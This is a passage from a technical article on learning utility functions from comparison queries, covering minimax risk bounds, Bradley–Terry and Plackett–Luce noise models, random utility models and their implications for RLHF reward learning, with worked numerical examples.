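where each maximum is over all pairs u₁ and u₂ in C. On the right is the most that a learner can lose by choosing the best rule for one function in the class when another is true. On the left, the learner chooses the best rule for the average of the two functions, and the bound is half the largest loss that this can cause.

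The lower bound holds because the larger of two losses is at least their average. If u₁ and u₂ are equally likely, the rule with the smallest average loss is the best rule for ū. Even that rule's average loss is at least half its loss under u₁.

The proof of the upper bound reverses the order of the game, so that the opponent first announces a probability for each function in C and the learner then picks the rule with the highest expected utility. The value of the game stays the same by a standard minimax theorem. The local minimax risk is therefore the average utility of a learner that knows which function is true, minus that of a learner that knows only the probabilities, with the probabilities chosen to maximize this difference. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information.

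The two bounds can be far apart, although Bhatia and colleagues describe them as nearly matching. In the first example of this section, before the learner uses x₃, f₁ can lose almost 0.25 and f₂ almost 0.0625. The upper bound is 0.25 and the lower bound is 0.031, while the true value is 0.05. The bounds are closest when the two possible losses are equal, and move apart as the losses become more unequal. The losses are equal in the coin-toss examples, where the unavoidable loss for k = 10 was 1/38, exactly the lower bound and half the upper one.

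The learner can achieve the local minimax risk exactly by choosing at random with the probabilities that minimize its worst expected loss over C. Bhatia and colleagues call this the randomized minimax robust estimator. In the example with 0.25 and 0.0625, it picks f₁ with probability 0.2 and f₂ with probability 0.8, so its expected loss is at most 0.05 under every function in the class. In the earlier example with frequencies of 0.499 and 0.501 and k = 10, it picks the rule for the context with the larger gap 98 percent of the time and loses less than 0.002 on average, while Comptron's estimates led to a loss of about 0.098.

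### The number of questions

The learner has to know C to use the robust rule. Bhatia and colleagues have the learner ask every k-comparison about its n sampled contexts, which takes on the order of nᵏ questions. With 1,000 contexts and k = 3, there are 166 million ways to choose three different contexts. For each choice, the learner has to ask three questions, one for each gap, to find out whether it outweighs the other two. That makes about 500 million questions, while Comptron needs about 5,000 even with k = 16.

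Earlier answers already imply the answers to many of these questions. For k = 2, the class depends only on which option is better in each context and on the order of the gaps. Asking about every pair of 1,000 contexts takes 499,500 questions, but a standard method can sort the gaps with fewer than 9,000 if there are no ties. For k = 3, the hyperplanes cut the space of gaps into fewer than 2^21,000 cells. If every question could rule out half of the remaining cells, 21,000 questions would be enough. Such questions may not exist, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a learner can do as well as the robust rule with far fewer questions.

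### Sets of consistent utilities in other work

Researchers in marketing and operations research also keep the set of all utility functions that fit a person's answers, called an ambiguity set. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) consider customers who value a product by a weighted sum of its attributes. Each choice between two products rules out the weights on one side of a hyperplane, so the remaining weights form a polyhedron.

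The older polyhedral method tries to cut this set roughly in half with each question, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the set long in other directions. Wei and colleagues instead find the smallest ball that contains the set and cut through its center in perpendicular directions, one for each dimension. They then construct a pair of products for each cut. If the answers contain no errors, each round reduces the set's diameter by at least a fixed proportion. In a pricing example with wireless headsets, they use the remaining set to find a cautious price for each customer.

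Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, apply the same idea to the utility of money. They scale the worst outcome to a utility of 0 and the best to 1, and assume that each additional dollar is worth no more than the one before. Their method finds the amount of money whose utility is least certain. If that utility could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the person chooses between receiving the amount for certain and a 70 percent chance of the best outcome. Either answer halves the range. They prove that, under moderate conditions, the set of possible utility functions shrinks to the true one as the person answers more questions.

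These sets shrink to a point because the learner can make the questions as fine as it likes. Successive questions about the amount of money might use probabilities of 80, 75 and 72.5 percent. With k-comparisons, 1/k limits how fine the steps can be, so the class C stops shrinking once the learner has asked every question.

The methods also differ in how they choose a decision. Chen and colleagues discuss preference robust optimization, which picks the decision with the highest worst-case utility over the set of utility functions. They warn that it can be overcautious when the set is large. For k-comparisons, every rule scores the same under this maximin criterion, but Chen and colleagues avoid that problem by fixing the utilities of the best and worst outcomes. The robust rule of Bhatia and colleagues minimizes regret instead.

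### Utilities with shared weights

Bhatia and colleagues assume nothing about how utilities in different contexts are related. If the same few weights determine utility in every context, the learner can work out the ratios between utility gaps from within-context comparisons alone.

Suppose the utility of a driving decision is 0.8 times its safety score plus 0.2 times its speed score. In one context, the better option is safer by 1 and slower by 0.2, so the utility gap is 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76. In another, it is safer by 0.9 and slower by 0.1, so the gap is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70. The ratio of the second gap to the first is about 0.92. The learner only has to find the weights to compute this ratio.

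The learner can estimate how a person weighs safety against speed by asking questions about a single context. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on speed. The learner offers two options, one safer by 1 − t and the other faster by t. The person prefers the safer option when w(1 − t) > (1 − w)t, that is, when w > t. The learner can set t to any value between 0 and 1, not only to fractions with small denominators, so ten questions that each halve the range of possible weights determine w to within 0.001.

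*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies linear utility functions over m features, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It treats predicting a person's answers to future questions separately from recovering the weights themselves. It also distinguishes between a passive learner, which receives pairs of options from an outside source, and an active learner, which can choose the pairs.

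With error-free answers, a passive learner can always learn to predict answers. The number of pairs it needs is roughly proportional to m divided by the acceptable error rate. Each answer shows which side of a hyperplane the difference between the two options lies on, so this is the standard problem of learning a linear classifier. If some set of weights would often predict wrongly, a large enough sample will probably contain a pair that rules it out.

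The same learner may find out nothing about the weights. Ge and colleagues give the example of a source that only provides pairs in which one option is better on every feature. A car that is both safer and faster is preferable whatever the weights are, so the learner can predict every answer. But someone who cares only about safety and someone who cares only about speed would give the same answers, so more pairs from that source don't help. The learner's predictions are reliable only for pairs like those it has seen, and it has no basis for a decision that trades safety against speed.

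An active learner can avoid this by asking about the trade-offs directly. Ge and colleagues prove that on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions are enough to find the weights to within a distance of ε. Their algorithm generalizes the search for w. It halves the set of possible weights along one direction at a time until the set fits into a small box, then returns the center of the box. For six features and an error of 0.05, five halvings in each of five directions, or 25 questions, are enough. The learner must be able to construct options with the features it needs, which may be difficult if the options are real products or pieces of text.

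Wrong answers can make even prediction hard for a passive learner. In the usual models of noise, a person answers almost at random when two options are nearly equal in value. Ge and colleagues show that the learner can need exponentially many answers when its source of pairs produces such near ties. They count every wrong prediction equally, though a mistake on a near tie loses very little utility. They also show that a passive learner needs only a moderate number of answers if the pairs are sufficiently spread out.

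### How much structure is enough

A weaker assumption is that each person's utility function is monotone, meaning that more of any objective is never worse, with no formula for the trade-offs. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can still be hard under this assumption, even with two people. In the worst case, any method that reliably finds an outcome with the highest total utility needs an amount of information from them that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

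Some outcomes do well on exactly half of the objectives and badly on the rest. There are 20 of them for six objectives and 184,756 for twenty. None is at least as good as another on every objective, so a monotone utility function can rate each one as acceptable or unacceptable independently of the others. The learner may therefore have to check a large share of them to find one that both people accept.

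The result concerns finding an exact optimum for two people, so it doesn't directly limit approximate learning from one person. For linear utilities, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions, which the algorithm of Ge and colleagues nearly matches. Because people make mistakes, Zilberstein and colleagues propose a different algorithm. It begins with questions that cut the set of possible weights through its center, then switches to a method adapted from Cohen-Addad and colleagues, which sorts a random sample of outcomes and uses that order to discard other outcomes that are worse. In simulations with six objectives, it needed nearly as few questions as the algorithm of Ge and colleagues and had 30 percent less error when answers were noisy.

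Zilberstein and colleagues used the algorithm to ask 26 people about heart transplant policy. Each question presented two sets of results for the whole transplant system, described by six figures such as life years gained per donor and one-year survival on the waiting list. In one question, the second option saved 692 more patients on the waiting list each year but gave 55 fewer transplants to people from disadvantaged communities. This is close to an ∞-comparison because people compare the overall results of two policies. Using six figures makes the question manageable, provided that they capture everything the person cares about.

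The algorithm needed about 40 questions per person on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The researchers then asked each participant ten more random questions. The estimated weights predicted 80 percent of the answers in which the participant preferred one option, or 94 percent if predictions that were wrong by at most 0.1 in utility count as correct. Among the 13 participants who explained their choices in writing, the linear formula predicted 82 percent of answers, while language models that also read the explanations reached at most 79 percent. The sample is small, and we can't tell from these figures whether the remaining errors come from inconsistent answers or from preferences that no weighted sum can describe.

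## What noisy answers reveal about gap sizes

A person who never makes mistakes picks the better option whether the utility gap is large or small, so their answers don't reveal its size. Someone who makes random errors will probably make more of them when the gap is small. The learner can then repeat a within-context comparison many times and estimate the gap from the share of wrong answers.

The learner can infer gap sizes from answer frequencies only if the error rate depends on the gap and the learner knows how. If the person is wrong in 10 percent of answers whatever the gap, the better option wins 90 percent of the time whether the choice involves a stop sign or a parking sign. The learner can still find the better option by majority vote, as Rob-Comptron does, but can't infer the gap size from the frequencies.

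### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that the person picks the better of two options is the logistic function of the utility gap g:

p = σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

The learner can turn this round to get the gap from the frequency:

g = ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose the person picks the better option in 75 percent of answers in one context and 90 percent in another. The odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the utility gaps are ln 3 (about 1.10) and ln 9 (about 2.20), and a mistake in the second context loses exactly twice as much utility. The learner gets this ratio from the error rates, without asking any question that covers both contexts. Error-free comparisons within each context could not establish it.

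The formula follows from a simple model in which a person forms an impression of each option, equal to its utility plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher impression. If the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavy tails, the probability of picking the better option is σ(gap/s), where s is the scale of the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model this way and makes explicit that s must equal 1.

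Setting s to 1 means measuring utility in units of noise. If utility runs from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.5 with a noise scale of 0.25 becomes g = 2. The learner doesn't need to know s to choose a decision rule, because s cancels out of the ratio between two gaps. But it cancels only if the noise has the same scale in both contexts.

### The price of separating nearly equal gaps

Suppose the learner knows that the gap in x₁ is g and wants to know whether the gap in x₂ is g or g(1 − ε). The smaller gap lowers the frequency of correct answers by about σ′(g)gε, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function σ. This slope equals σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is also the variance of a single answer.

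A standard measure of the information in one answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which an answer shifts the log-odds towards the true hypothesis. For a small change in frequency, it is roughly the square of the change divided by twice the variance:

(σ′(g)gε)²/(2σ′(g)) = ½σ′(g)g²ε²

To keep the probability of a wrong conclusion at 5 percent in either case, the number of answers the learner needs is about 5.4 divided by the information per answer. This number grows as 1/ε² as ε shrinks. The table uses ε = 0.05.

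| Gap g | Better option chosen, gap g | Better option chosen, gap 0.95g | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.50% | 52.37% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 22,000 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 90.7% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.67% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 49,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.993% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 950,000 |

The approximation is least accurate for g = 10, where a direct calculation gives about 740,000 answers. If the learner must also measure the gap in x₁, it needs roughly twice as many answers in each context.

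A near tie is hard to measure because 5 percent of a small gap is very small compared with the noise, and the person chooses either option with almost equal probability under both hypotheses. A very large gap is hard to measure because only mistakes distinguish the two hypotheses, and the person almost never makes one. On average, the person makes one mistake in about 22,000 answers when g = 10 and one in about 13,000 when g = 9.5. The gap is easiest to measure at g ≈ 2.4, where about one answer in 12 is wrong.

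The difficulty with near ties matters less for decisions, because misjudging a small gap by 5 percent can cost very little utility.

The table can also describe several people facing the same pair of contexts. If a person answers more carefully and their noise scale halves, g doubles even though the utilities stay the same. Compared with someone at g = 2.4, a person about four times as reliable would have to answer nearly a hundred times as many questions before the learner could separate the gaps. As the noise approaches zero, so does the information in a within-context answer, and the learner is back in the error-free case with k = 1.

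Noise lets the learner repeat questions instead of asking long ones. An error-free question must grow in length as 1/ε, while the number of noisy within-context answers grows as 1/ε².

The learner can do much better on large gaps if it asks noisy 2-comparisons. If it asks whether it is better to be right in x₁ or in x₂, and the person judges the totals with the same logistic noise, the probability of choosing x₁ is σ(g₁ − g₂). This is 62 percent for gaps of 10 and 9.5, compared with 50 percent for equal gaps, and fewer than 200 answers are enough to tell these cases apart. Judging two contexts at once may well be harder, but even if it doubled the variance of the noise, about 350 answers would be enough. A 2-comparison helps because it subtracts one large gap from the other, which leaves a difference comparable to the noise. It doesn't have this advantage when both gaps are already close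 to zero.

### What ranking more options adds

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to K options in one context. It assumes that a person picks the best option with probabilities proportional to e^u, where u is each option's utility in noise units, then picks the second best from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. If three options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, they come first with probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. Once the best option is removed, the person picks the middle option over the worst with probability 0.731, so the probability of the full order from best to worst is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49 percent.

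In this model, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are present, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The learner can therefore estimate the gap between two options as the logarithm of the ratio of their winning frequencies. Here 66.5 divided by 24.5 is about e, so the gap is about 1.

How much a larger K helps depends on whether the person reports the whole order or only the winner. For whole orders, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, prove a lower bound on the total squared error of any unbiased estimate of N utilities. If M people each rank K items, the worst-case error is at least

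(N − 1)²/(M(K − H)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

The quantity K − H is the total information in one ranking of equally good options. The corresponding quantity is 1/2 for a single comparison and 1 − 1/K for a winner chosen from K options. Dividing by 1/2 converts each into a number of independent comparisons:

| Options K | Winner only | Full ranking | Pairs in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
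| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 5.43 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 12.3 | 36 |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but gives only about as much information about the gaps as 12 independent comparisons, because the pairs share the same random impressions. Learning only the winner always gives less information than two independent comparisons, however many options it beats.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, find the same contrast when the learner chooses its questions adaptively. The learner wants to find an option that is nearly the best of N, meaning that it would beat the best with probability above 1/2 − α. It may fail with probability at most δ. Each question contains K options, and the person reports the top m in order. Up to constant factors, any algorithm needs at least

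- (N/α²) ln(1/(2.4δ)) questions when the person reports only the winner
- (N/(mα²)) ln(1/(2.4δ)) questions when the person reports the top m
- (N/(Kα²)) ln(1/(2.4δ)) questions when the person ranks all K

For 100 options and α = 0.05, N/α² is 40,000. Reporting the top five divides this by five, and ranking ten options divides it by ten. When only the winner is reported, however, the bound is the same for K = 2 and K = 50, because two effects cancel. A larger question includes more options, but an answer helps to separate two particular options only if one of them wins, which happens in about 2/K of the answers when all options are similar.

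Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) proves a similar reduction in queries for finding the exact best option. Its bound adds a number of queries for each inferior option, and reporting the top m reduces that number by a factor of up to m. The reduction stops once an option is so clearly inferior that ruling it out takes hardly any queries.

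These results concern finding the best option. Hajek and colleagues show that estimating all N utilities requires the total number of items ranked, MK, to be at least of order N, and that order N log N is enough if each person receives a random set. Ignoring constants, 1,000 items in rankings of five require at least about 200 rankings, and about 1,400 are enough. The constants can be large. If utilities range from −b to b and K is above 2, the upper bound on the error contains a factor of e^(4b). The bound is useful only when b is moderate, because we cannot tell from any number of rankings how far ahead an item is if it always comes first.

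The same problem appears in the bounds that Zhu and colleagues prove for rewards that are linear in d known features. With n pairwise answers that cover all the features, the typical error in the estimated gaps is at most

C√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The error again falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. If rewards lie between −B′ and B′, the paper sets γ to the logistic slope at B′. Two such rewards can differ by 2B′, however, and the corresponding bound for rankings split into pairs uses the slope at 2B′. With B′ = 5, this slope is that of the g = 10 row in the table above, about 0.000045, which makes the guarantee very weak.

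For a model fitted to whole K-item rankings, the bound has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root and an even smaller γ, e^(−4B′). By this bound, ranking more options would weaken the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof, and their large-sample result favors fitting whole rankings.

Accurate gap estimates on the compared pairs don't guarantee a good choice either. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which picking the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset, because an option that rarely appears in the data can get a high estimate by chance. In the same problem, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n because it lowers its estimates for options with little data.

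### Choices without a noise formula

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) shows how much a learner can find out when it doesn't know the noise formula. The paper assumes that each option's random error comes from the same log-concave distribution. Log-concave distributions are single-peaked and include the normal and the logistic. The learner knows only an upper bound V on the variance.

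Their "resolution factor" η links the gap g to the probability that the better option ranks higher:

p = 1/2 + η(g)/2, with η(g) ≥ min(2/3, g/√(6V))

If V is 1 and the gap is 0.5, η is at least 0.204, so the better option ranks higher at least 60 percent of the time. This is enough for the learner to recover the order of any two options whose utilities differ by at least some tolerance t. When t is small, the learner needs on the order of V/t² full rankings, up to logarithmic factors. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

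If the person reports only the winner, the number of queries needed is on the order of V/(P_min·t²), where P_min is the smallest probability that any option has of winning. If an option wins one time in 1,000, the learner needs about 1,000 times as many queries as under the first formula. An earlier result under the Plackett–Luce model required far fewer queries, but it measured errors in e^u instead of u. Utilities of −5 and −7 differ by 2, but their values of e^u differ by only 0.006, so a learner could confuse a bad option with a much worse one at almost no penalty.

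The learner can use the resolution factor to put an upper bound on a gap, but not to measure it. If the better option ranks higher 60 percent of the time and V is 1, the gap is at most 0.49. But the true noise may be much smaller than V allows, so the gap could also be close to zero.

If the noise is the same in every context, a higher frequency of correct answers still means a larger gap. With two options per context and no further assumptions about the formula linking gap to frequency, the learner finds out only the order of the gaps, which it could also get from error-free 2-comparisons. If the noise is also log-concave, the learner finds out slightly more, because the frequency rises ever more slowly as the gap grows. A gap that produces 60 percent correct answers is then at most a quarter of one that produces 90 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio would be about 0.18.

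A general random utility model assumes even less, since the errors need not be independent or have the same distribution. The person draws a utility for every option from some joint distribution, then picks the option with the highest utility from those on offer, called the slate. In *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates*, Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2024) ask how large the slates a learner observes must be for it to predict the person's choices from all slates. As in the k-comparison problem, the learner has unlimited data and knows the exact probability of each choice from the slates it observes.

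With n options in total, a learner that can use all slates of up to a large enough constant multiple of √n options can predict every choice probability to within a small constant error. If slates are kept below a certain smaller multiple of √n, two models can agree on every permitted slate, yet when all n options are available, one gives a particular option a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. The required slate size therefore grows in proportion to √n, up to a constant factor, and is on the order of 100 for 10,000 options.

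The proof starts from the fact that an option wins a slate when it beats every rival in it. Small slates therefore give the probability that an option beats any few rivals at once, but the learner needs the probability that it beats all of them. Chierichetti and colleagues relate this to the known computer science problem of approximating the logical AND of n bits with a polynomial. The lowest degree that works is about √n.

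Pairwise choices may reveal little about how people choose among three options. Suppose half the population ranks the options 1, 3, 2 and the other half ranks them 2, 3, 1. In a second population, all six orders are equally common. Every pairwise comparison is an even split in both populations, yet option 3 is nobody's favorite in the first and the favorite of a third of people in the second. Chierichetti and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that the learner needs smaller slates as well as maximum-size ones. Under Plackett–Luce, pairwise frequencies would determine all other choices, so both populations would have to look like the second.

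In a general random utility model, even knowing every choice leaves gap sizes undetermined, for the same reason that error-free rankings do. Chierichetti and colleagues accordingly define their models as probability distributions over orders, without utilities. The √n result is about predicting choices, not estimating gap sizes.

### When the formula is wrong

If the learner uses the wrong formula, its estimated gaps converge to the wrong values. Suppose the person's noise is normal instead of logistic, and the gaps in two contexts are 1 and 3 standard deviations of that noise. The better option wins 84.1 percent of the time in the first context and 99.87 percent in the second. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these frequencies into gaps of 1.67 and 6.61, a ratio of 3.96 instead of 3.

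Misestimating the ratio of utility gaps can change which rule the learner chooses. Suppose one rule is wrong only in the first context, another is wrong only in the second, and the first context is 3.5 times as common. If the utility gap in the second context is 3 times the gap in the first, the second rule is better, because 3.5 is more than 3. But the learner estimates the ratio as 3.96, so it chooses the first rule, and more answers only make it more confident in that wrong choice.

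The learner can test the formula if a context has at least three options. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add: if a beats b 75 percent of the time and b beats c 75 percent of the time, a must beat c 90 percent of the time. With normal noise, a would beat c 91.1 percent of the time. Even if the learner knew the first two frequencies exactly, it would need about 7,000 answers comparing a with c to tell the two formulas apart. The formulas differ more when mistakes are rare, but the learner then sees few mistakes from which to tell them apart.

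Careless answers can distort estimated gaps even more than assuming the wrong bell curve for the noise. Suppose a person follows Bradley–Terry but answers 2 percent of questions at random. They then choose the better option at most 99 percent of the time, however large the gap. A Bradley–Terry fit that ignores the random answers makes gaps of 6 and 10 look nearly equal, estimating them as 4.38 and 4.59.

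*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* raises a more basic objection with two pairs of responses. The first pair differs only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People reject the worse response nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

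When two responses are identical except for a spelling error, the model's assumption of equal noise fails. Any misjudgment of their shared text affects both impressions equally and cancels out, so very little noise remains and even a trivial gap produces nearly unanimous answers. A comparison between two long and very different responses may be much noisier, although the difference matters more. How often people choose one response over the other measures how easily they can see which is better, and this need not match how much the difference matters.

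Differences between people cause a similar problem. If 70 percent of answers favor one response, everyone may have the same small gap of 0.85 and make frequent mistakes, or 70 percent of people may firmly prefer that response while 30 percent firmly prefer the other. In the second case, the average gap could favor the minority's choice if the minority cares much more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof that pairwise answers can't identify how preferences vary across annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

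Fitting the model to error-free answers produces gaps whose sizes have little to do with the person's utilities. The likelihood keeps rising as the fitted gaps grow, so their size depends on whatever limits their growth, such as a penalty on large rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as assuming a particular kind of structured noise, and uses linear programming to fit the reward function when preferences have no noise.

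A wrong formula can even reverse the sign of a difference between groups of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a prompt with four responses, a, b, c and d, whose pairwise preferences don't fit the logistic formula. A weighted average of the true log-odds favors a and b over c and d by 0.316, but the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits the full preference distribution gives a and b a lower average score, by 0.066. Since this reward is already the best fit to the full distribution, collecting more answers wouldn't correct the reversal.

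Some methods don't specify the link function, the formula that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) develops a reinforcement learning algorithm that works when this function is unknown. According to the paper, methods based on Bradley–Terry can lose a non-negligible amount of performance when people don't follow that model exactly. Such an algorithm can find improvements without first measuring every gap, but it doesn't turn choice frequencies into gaps.

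*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* provides some direct evidence on how well Bradley–Terry rewards match the strength of people's preferences. It collected statements of how much people would pay for the better of two responses. On held-out data, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices with Bradley–Terry. The first model had an advantage, because it was trained on the quantity that both had to predict. The paper also reports that the distribution of the amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic. This is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry, which describes how answers vary for one pair, not how gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

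In practice, the learner often can't observe the frequencies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt. A single answer is compatible with any gap, so a reward model has to pool answers from different pairs that it treats as similar. Its estimated gaps then depend on which pairs it groups together as well as on the noise formula.

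## What the limits mean for reward learning from preferences

Standard preference training of a language model is a case of k = 1, with prompts as contexts and responses as decisions. The language model is the decision rule, and the decision class contains every model that training could produce. Error-free answers to comparison queries don't show which prompts matter more, and the harm this does depends on how often training has to accept worse responses to one prompt to get better responses to another.

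### When prompts compete

Prompts compete only if no reachable model gives the best response to all of them. One cause is limited capacity, because a finite network can't treat every possible prompt separately. Another is a constraint on how far training can move the model from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this constraint as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When developers optimize the language model against the reward model, they limit the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

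A KL limit forces trade-offs even if capacity is unlimited. Suppose two equally common prompts have two responses each, and the starting model picks either response with probability one half. The utility gap g is 0.9 for the serious prompt and 0.1 for the minor one. A learner given the gaps should choose the better response with probability σ(g/β), where β is the same for both prompts and depends on the KL limit, so it raises that probability much more on the serious prompt. If the learner is told only which responses are better, the gaps could just as well be swapped. It then minimizes its worst-case loss across the two possibilities by raising the probability of the better response equally on both prompts.

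| Average KL limit | Better response, serious prompt | Better response, minor prompt | Better response, equal movement | Loss from not knowing the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 52% | 65% | 0.020 |
| 0.26 | 95% | 58% | 84% | 0.036 |
| 0.40 | 99.99% | 73% | 91% | 0.029 |
| 0.69 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The loss disappears at both ends of the table. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which studies policies that must stay within a fixed radius of a reference, notes that a radius of zero leaves nothing to learn. At a radius of 0.69 (ln 2), the model can always give the better response, so the decision class is no longer misspecified. Bhatia and colleagues show that in that case, not knowing the utilities adds nothing to the excess risk.

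The harm is also small if the class is only slightly misspecified. Suppose some reachable model gives the best response to 98 percent of prompts. A learner that picks the model with the fewest mistakes then loses at most 0.02 on average, since each mistake loses at most 1. The learner needs no information about the sizes of the gaps.

### Routing prompts to circuits

Zhao and colleagues' model of post-training assumes limited capacity. A pretrained language model contains m circuits, each a way of producing a response, such as answering directly or checking every step. One function maps each prompt to an internal representation, and another maps each representation to a circuit, possibly at random. Post-training can change both functions but not the circuits.

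They base this picture on evidence that post-training mostly reinforces abilities a model already has. For instance, reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and training on another model's reasoning can help even when that reasoning is wrong. There are far more prompts than representations, so many prompts have to share a routing, even if different circuits would suit them best.

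The learner in this model can request comparisons of any two circuits on any prompt, any number of times, and the answers contain no errors. Any remaining loss must therefore come from the form of the answers rather than a shortage of data.

The paper begins with three prompts, three circuits and a single representation, so the language model must use the same circuit for everything. These utilities fit the example:

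| Circuit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate points for its place in each ranking, here 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last. It picks A, although C has the highest total utility. Voting theorists would call C a compromise candidate, because it is never the best circuit for a prompt but does reasonably well on all of them.

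Other voting rules don't solve the problem. If the utilities of C were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, every comparison would have the same answer as in the first case, but C would total only 1.3 and A would be the right choice. Choosing A loses 0.1 per prompt in the first case, and choosing C loses 0.23 per prompt in the second.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to Borda count in this setting. If every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit that pools the answers from all prompts gives higher rewards to circuits that win more of their comparisons. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons, C wins 1/2 and B wins 1/3, so the fitted rewards are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B.

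A reward model that can tell the prompts apart makes the same choice here. Error-free answers give it only the order of the three circuits on each prompt. If the fit penalizes large rewards in the same way on every prompt, it spaces the three rewards evenly, with the same gap on every prompt. A again has the highest total reward across prompts.

### A ratio that grows with the number of circuits

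Theorem 3.3 generalizes the example to any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons. If prompts greatly outnumber circuits and representations, there is always a utility function for which the best reachable model gets on the order of √m times as much utility as the model the method returns, where m is the number of circuits. This remains true even if the circuits' utilities must add up to 1 on every prompt.

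The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts at random into h groups, where h is about √m. On prompts in group i, circuit i is best and the other circuits follow in a fixed order. The learner sees only these orders.
2. Show that the prompts sharing a representation are a nearly even mix of all the groups, whichever representation function the learner picks. This holds because chance differences between groups are small when there are enough prompts.
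3. For each representation, find a group whose best circuit the learner uses with probability at most 1/h. Give that circuit a utility of almost 1 on that group's prompts and the other circuits almost 0. On all other prompts, give every circuit a utility of about 1/m.

The learner's model earns at most about 1/h² from the important prompts and 1/m from the rest. The best model routes each representation to the circuit that the learner neglected and earns about 1/h. With 100 circuits and 10 groups, the averages are about 0.019 and 0.109, a ratio of 5.7. With 10,000 circuits and 100 groups, they are about 0.0002 and 0.0101, a ratio of 51. (The printed proof gives the unimportant prompts a tie-breaker that always puts circuit 1 first, which contradicts the orders in step 1. Giving each group's own circuit a slightly larger bonus repairs this.)

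The ratio rises from 5.7 to 51, but the utility lost falls from 0.09 to 0.01. This happens because the utilities on each prompt must add up to 1, so a random choice among many circuits yields very little utility. Without that requirement, the absolute loss can be much larger. With only two groups, and utilities close to zero on the unimportant prompts, the learner gets a utility of at most 1/4, while the best model gets 1/2. The loss of 1/4 equals the limit for a coin toss between two rules at k = 1.

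The random grouping is the proof's least realistic feature. It makes the choice of best circuit follow no pattern a network could learn, whereas a real model can often recognize a medical question and respond more carefully. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every utility function, but it doesn't show that realistic utilities produce a loss of this size. The full version of the theorem also gives a weaker bound when there are fewer prompts per representation. If the number of representations is close to the number of prompts, the guaranteed ratio no longer grows with m.

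### When noise does not reveal the stakes

Noisy answers can reveal gap sizes if the learner knows the noise formula, but Zhao and colleagues use Theorem 3.4 to argue that this does not remove the problem. The theorem uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model with "linear scores", in which the probability of choosing one of two responses is its utility divided by the sum of both utilities.

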